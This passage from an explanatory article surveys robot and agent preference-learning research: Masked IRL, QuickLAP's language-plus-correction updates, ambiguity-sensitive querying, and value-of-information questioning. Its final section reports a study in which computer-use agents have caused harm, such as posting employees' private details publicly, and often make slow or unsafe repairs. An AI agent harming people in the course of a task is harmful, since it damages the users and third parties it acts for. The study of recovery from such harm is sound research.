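| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Most of the mistakes were extra numbers in the mask, which make it less useful but don't hide anything from the network. Clarification slightly lowered recall, probably because a wrong guess makes the mask select the wrong object. The soft penalty matters most for mistakes of this second kind.

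On preferences it had not trained on, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than the earlier method with ambiguous ones. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers trained on the clarifications from the most accurate of the five rounds, and a robot in someone's home wouldn't know which round that was. The prompt also contained worked examples of both kinds of omission, including "Stay away" itself, so everyday speech is likely to be harder to interpret.

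For a test on a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations by hand, 24 for each of 50 preferences. Masked IRL again had the highest win rate on new preferences, without any further training. The researchers also used each learned reward to pick one of the test paths and measured how far that path fell short of the best one. With the language model's masks, Masked IRL's average shortfall was 44.8% smaller than the earlier method's. The method therefore works with real, imperfect demonstrations, at least when experts give them to match an assigned preference. The robot test did not include the clarification step.

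### Combining a push with a sentence

Masked IRL trains on demonstrations collected beforehand. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Bobu's group presented at the RSS conference in 2026, updates the reward while the robot is working, using a physical correction and a sentence given together. In the paper's example, a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from some traffic cones and says "Stay far from the cones!" The steering also moves the car off the centre of its lane and perhaps closer to a puddle, so a system that learned only from the steering would adjust the weights of all these features.

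QuickLAP queries a language model twice. The first query returns the features that the driver is talking about. The second returns a proposed change for each feature's weight, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model also receives a summary of how the correction changed each feature. The system then updates each weight separately:

change = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

- ΔΦ is the difference the correction made to the feature, compared with the robot's own plan.
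- μ is the change in weight that the language model proposes.
- σ² is the uncertainty of that proposal. It is close to zero when the model is confident and large when it isn't.
- Λ sets how strongly the update holds the weight at its current value. It is low for features the driver is talking about and high for the rest.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule and gives the change x that maximises xΔΦ − Λx²/2 − (μ − x)²/(2σ²). The first term favours moving the weight in the direction of the correction, the second keeps it near its current value, and the third pulls it towards the language model's proposal.

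Suppose ΔΦ = 0.5 and μ = 1. The last column below leaves the correction out of the formula, so the change is μ / (Λσ² + 1).

| Language model's reading | σ² | Λ | Change | Change without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Vague | 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Vague, and the driver isn't talking about this feature | 10 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

If the reading is confident, the weight moves by nearly all of the language model's proposed change, while a vague reading moves it by close to what the correction alone would give (0.5). The weight of an unattended feature hardly changes. In the driving experiments, Λ was about a million for such features, so their weights changed even less. The researchers also limited μ to five times the size of ΔΦ, so a sentence can't change the weight of a feature that the correction didn't affect.

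### Simulated drivers and real ones

In simulation, the team compared QuickLAP with learning from corrections alone. They also tried a version that used the language model only to select the relevant features. They measured the normalized mean squared error (NMSE), the gap between the learned and true weights on a common scale, where lower is better. These are the results after four corrections, averaged over six phrasings that ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone":

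| Driving scene | Correction only | Correction to selected features | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The error fell by over 70%, the figure in the paper's abstract, in the two simpler scenes, but by 23% and 35% with other cars on the road. In a separate task in which a simulated arm carried a block around an obstacle, the error fell by 56%, from 0.102 to 0.044. Selecting the relevant features lowered it only to 0.100, so the gain came from the changes the language model proposed. Across the driving scenes, even the vague instruction "Be careful" roughly halved the error, from 0.514 to 0.277, and "Steer clear of the cone" lowered it to 0.167.

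The researchers also tested a "language only" version, which leaves the correction out of the formula. In simulation it did as well as the full method, with an error of 0.043 on the arm task and 0.202 in the busiest driving scene. Despite the name, the language model still received a summary of how the correction had changed each feature. Removing that summary too raised the error considerably, because the model couldn't determine what a phrase like "Careful!" referred to.

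A pilot study gave similar results. Twelve expert users steered a simulated arm with a 3D mouse while explaining their corrections aloud. Both versions of QuickLAP learned more accurately than the method without language, and the two versions were about equally accurate.

The 15 non-experts in the next study drove a simulated car with a real steering wheel. Each tried all three methods, in different road scenes. This time the full method had a significantly lower error than language only (p = .015) and corrections only (p = .040), and participants ranked it above both. They also rated it as more understandable and more collaborative than learning from corrections alone. Ratings for ease of use and predictability did not differ significantly. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had to both steer and speak with every method.

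Language alone failed with these drivers because their sentences didn't match the robot's features as closely as the simulated drivers' did. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", but the robot had a feature for staying centred in a lane and none for which lane to be in. The language model's confidence is low in such cases, so in the vague row of the worked example, the language-only update moves the weight by only 0.09. The full update still moves it by 0.55, mostly because of the steering.

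Sometimes what people said made up for mistakes in their steering. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and the words prevented the wrong update that a method using only the steering would usually make. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model corrected this because the scene had a cone and no coin.

The researchers first showed participants the driving style they were to teach, so the study tested how well people could convey an assigned preference rather than their own. Each update took roughly three to six seconds, including recording, transcription and both queries. That was fast enough for the study, but the researchers suggest using smaller local models for faster vehicles.

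### When a confident reading is wrong

In QuickLAP, Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the language model's confidence values are reasonably accurate, and they leave explicit calibration to future work. If the model misreads a sentence with high confidence, σ² is close to zero and the physical correction has almost no influence.

*Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint from Bobu's group and Luca Carlone, describes a way to turn sentences such as "I left my backpack on the table" into probability maps of a 3D scene. A language model lists the tables the speaker might mean and gives each a probability. A separate network, trained on thousands of descriptions of objects in known positions, then predicts where on each table the backpack is likely to be. The robot combines the resulting map with data from its camera.

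When the researchers used a language model to predict positions as well, its predictions were badly overconfident. On a scale where 3 is perfect calibration and higher values mean overconfidence, it scored 72 in familiar scenes and 172 in new ones, while the trained network scored 1.8 and 3.4. The researchers then combined each kind of prediction with the camera's observations. In the 44 runs where the camera saw the object at some point, the version with the trained network put 22.3% of the probability on the right place, compared with 13.0% for the best alternative. On a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, all three versions that used general-purpose models for positions did worse than the camera alone. In ten other runs, where the camera never saw the object, even those versions did better than the camera alone.

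These errors were about places, so they don't show that QuickLAP's interpretations of preferences are equally overconfident. Naveen and colleagues could train and test their network against each object's true position, but calibrating QuickLAP the same way would be harder because it would require many sentences paired with the speakers' true reward weights, which nobody can observe directly.

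## Fallible teachers, and when a machine should ask

Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that people act consistently on what they care about. If the cup's distance from the laptop changes from one demonstration to the next, the robot concludes that the distance matters little and gives it a low weight. Bobu thinks this puts too much trust in people. She told Woods that people are "imperfect, messy, and biased", and that engineers shouldn't treat their data "as coming from an oracle". People also have limited attention and patience, so a robot can't keep asking for more data.

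Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, apply this to the coffee cup. Someone who guides the arm by hand has to keep the cup upright and avoid collisions, and may have little attention left for the laptop. The distance from the laptop then varies even though the person cares about it, and the robot learns to pass too close.

### Indifference and inattention

In her doctoral work, Bobu used a single number β to detect input that the robot's features couldn't explain. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person pays to that feature:

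P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

As before, θ is how much the person cares about a feature. But θ and β affect behaviour only through their product, which causes a problem:

| The person and the laptop | θ | β | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and pays attention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cares but is concentrating on the cup | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows predict identical demonstrations, so more of the same kind wouldn't help the robot tell them apart. Instead, it has to draw the person's attention to the laptop and see what changes. This method is called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ).

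### Finding the doubtful feature

The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the initial demonstrations. Some features naturally vary more than others, so it needs a baseline for each. The researchers simulate people who attend to every possible combination of features, and record how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't.

With four features, there are 16 possible sets of neglected features. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is five times as likely if the teacher neglected that feature as if they attended to it. Every set that includes laptop distance then gains a factor of five over the same set without it. The robot multiplies these factors across the features, weights each set by how plausible it was to begin with, and picks the most probable one.

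The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. Contextual feature queries also name a feature, but with these queries the robot doesn't have to work out which feature needs attention.

Finally, the robot learns a single set of weights θ from all the demonstrations. It uses a low β for the laptop in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. A person concentrating on the laptop in the new demonstrations may let the cup tilt, and the low β for tilt keeps the robot from taking this as a sign that spills don't matter.

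Merker and colleagues point out that a feature can also be underspecified because it hardly changes during training, a case the variance test can miss. If the laptop always sits at the far edge of the workspace, for example, its distance from the cup might vary very little, and the robot could mistake this for careful attention to that distance.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup near a laptop and a person. The relevant features were the distances from the laptop and the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup was. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then gave up to five more on request. ASQ learned better rewards than a method that asked about randomly chosen features, and did nearly as well as a version that was told which features the teacher had neglected. Its advantage varied with the neglected features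 and was small for height, because paths that did well on the other three features often did well on height too.

The researchers then added four distracting objects: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. A language model, GPT-5.2, judged which features a typical person would consider necessary, and the robot dropped the rest. ASQ still matched or beat the random requests. But the researchers had instructed the model to reject any feature whose relevance was unclear, so if an owner wanted the cup kept away from the bowl, the robot would probably never ask about it.

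### Twelve people and a real arm

The user study tested whether people give better demonstrations when the robot names the feature it is uncertain about. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task as it understood it. In the third, it named the uncertain feature. In each condition, every participant gave three demonstrations for the distance from a person and three for the distance from the laptop.

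The researchers learned a reward from these and a fixed set of initial demonstrations. They evaluated it by measuring the true reward of the paths it ranked highest, scaled by the range of true rewards among the test paths.

| Condition | Mean change in normalized reward | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| With an explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 |

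Only the explanation improved the reward on average, by about 2% of the scale, and it differed significantly from each of the other conditions (p < .001). Workload did not differ significantly between conditions, probably because everyone moved the same arm through the same task the same number of times. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One who liked watching the robot found it easier to make a small change to an existing path than to start from a description of the problem.

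The improvement also depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. The main comparison used the two sets of β values only in the explanation condition. Without them, that condition scored −0.017, about the same as the other two. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant, so the study doesn't show that an explanation by itself produces better demonstrations. The main benefit of an explanation is that it justifies assuming the person was attending to a particular feature, an assumption that wasn't justified in the other conditions.

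The explanation changed what people did. Most participants said they had emphasised the feature it named, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem. They also became less consistent about the other features, which the weighting is designed to handle.

But the average distance from the named object hardly changed, and participants differed more from one another. In the task about the person, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with the explanation. The explanation told people which feature to think about, but not what sort of example the robot needed. Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the request in two ways. Some showed the robot a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer, while others moved the arm as far away as they could.

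The study also left out two difficult parts of the problem. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the effect of a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also told participants all four goals beforehand and reminded them before each condition, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent to the laptop. The study therefore tested only inattention, although the method is meant to distinguish inattention from indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

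Comparisons might also be easier for people than more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), the robot uses a similar diagnosis to find pairs of trajectories that resolve the doubt, and the person only has to choose one trajectory from each pair.

### When a question is worth asking

ASQ helps a robot decide what to ask about, but not whether the answer is worth the person's time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for language-model agents. Bobu was one of the two senior authors of the paper, which was presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026.

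They define the value of a question as

(expected payoff of the best action after the answer) − (expected payoff of the best action now).

The agent subtracts the cost of asking from this value and picks the question with the highest result. If no question is worth its cost, the agent acts.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its user wants flight A and a 40% chance that they want flight B. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0, so booking A immediately has an expected value of 0.6. A question that reveals which flight the user wants would guarantee the right booking, so it is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the right booking is worth 10, the same question is worth 10 − 6 = 4. If asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5, the agent should ask only in the second case, even though it is 60% confident in both.

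The value also depends on how reliable the answer is:

| Chance that the answer points to the right flight | Value if the payoff is 1 | Value if the payoff is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, an answer still changes the agent's confidence in A, raising it to 69% or lowering it to 50%. But B never becomes the better choice, so asking has no value, however high the stakes.

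In practice, a language model supplies all the probabilities. The researchers give it a list of possibilities, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases, and it estimates how likely each one is. It then predicts how the user would answer a question in each case, and works out how each possible answer would change its estimates. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and looks only one question ahead.

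The usual alternative is a confidence threshold, where the agent keeps asking until it is, say, 90% sure. A fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes. In one of the paper's examples, each question subtracted 0.05 from the agent's reward, a correct guess at an animal added 1, and a correct medical diagnosis added 10. The value-of-information agent stopped asking about the animal at 55% confidence and guessed correctly, while a 90% threshold would have required about twice as many questions. In the medical case, the threshold agent reached its threshold early and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked several more questions and gave the right one.

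Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. They report no live participants. Each stand-in user had a known goal, such as a particular animal, a disease from a real doctor-patient conversation, a set of flight preferences or a specific product.

According to the paper, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These are the scores for Gemini on the combined animal and medical tasks, after subtracting the cost of the questions:

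| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The method lost at the two highest costs. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't expect to do worse than one that never asks, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The count of 18 also seems to include small shortfalls as matches. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, for instance, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, while a fixed schedule of up to 20 questions scored 14.40.

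Still, the alternatives needed a different setting for each task and penalty for asking, while the new method had no threshold to tune, so Dong and colleagues call it "parameter-free". But someone still has to decide how much a right answer is worth and how much a question bothers the user, and the paper uses the same penalty for every question. The language models' probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnosis, where the stakes are higher, than for animals.

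### Acting first, or asking too late

Sometimes it is better to act and let the user object. In the flight example, suppose the agent can change a wrong booking without harm. The user has to answer a question every time if the agent asks first, but has to correct it only 40% of the time if it acts first. Even if a correction takes twice as much effort as an answer, acting first takes the user less effort on average (0.4 × 2 = 0.8, compared with 1 for asking).

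Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this possibility into a similar method. In tests on ambiguous questions, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct its answers. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users in the question-answering tests, and the researchers say the method still needs testing with real people.

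An answer also becomes less useful as the agent commits to a course of action. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by removing details from instructions and supplying them at fixed points during a task. In one set of tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, agents without the missing detail succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. This rose to 78% when the detail was supplied 10% of the way through the task, but only to 50% when it was supplied 30% of the way through. Missing details about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway through.

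When Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so, on average, about halfway through, which is too late if the goal is unclear. In Dong and colleagues' set-up, the agent asks all its questions before it commits to an action, so waiting to ask never wastes work.

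### Repairing the damage

A correction takes little effort only if the mistake is easy to undo. An agent that posts employees' private details in a public channel has already done harm and must decide what to do next. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), with Bobu as senior author, studied what people want in such cases.

The team used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which a computer-use agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. They used comments from 20 people with programming skills to identify eight qualities that matter in a plan, including speed, thoroughness and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people then rated pairs of plans on these qualities and chose the plan from each pair that they would want the agent to carry out, which produced 1,130 comparisons.

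People preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs. With the other ratings held equal, one extra point for speed on a five-point scale raised a plan's odds of being chosen by 29%, and one extra point for focus raised them by 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds by 27%. The other five qualities had no clear effect overall, but some mattered more in particular settings. For example, respect for the user's choices and good communication mattered more in scenarios about mental health support.

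Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs and agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues think this reflects real differences in values, but careless ratings could also explain it. If the differences are real, a model trained on everyone's choices will suit some users badly, and the researchers suggest personalising recovery to each user's tolerance for risk.

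To test agents, the team built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a real Linux desktop. In each, the agent had either 15 or 50 steps to repair the harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tasks alone and with two kinds of help. With help, it wrote ten plans and carried out the one judged best, either by GPT-4.1 using the list of eight qualities or by a small reward model trained on the 1,130 comparisons.

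People then watched pairs of videos of the attempts and chose between them. From their choices, the researchers estimated that people would prefer the version with the reward model to Claude alone 67% of the time, and the version with the list to Claude alone 61% of the time. The help made the most difference when the agent had only 15 steps. The reward model's lead over the list was too small to be certain, and an automated judge ranked the list higher.

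These figures compare the agents with one another, so they don't measure how often any of them fully repaired the harm. Li and colleagues write that the unaided agent did poorly and that its repairs were often slow or unsafe. Every agent also started with a description of the harm it had caused. Outside the benchmark, an agent would first have to notice that something had gone wrong.
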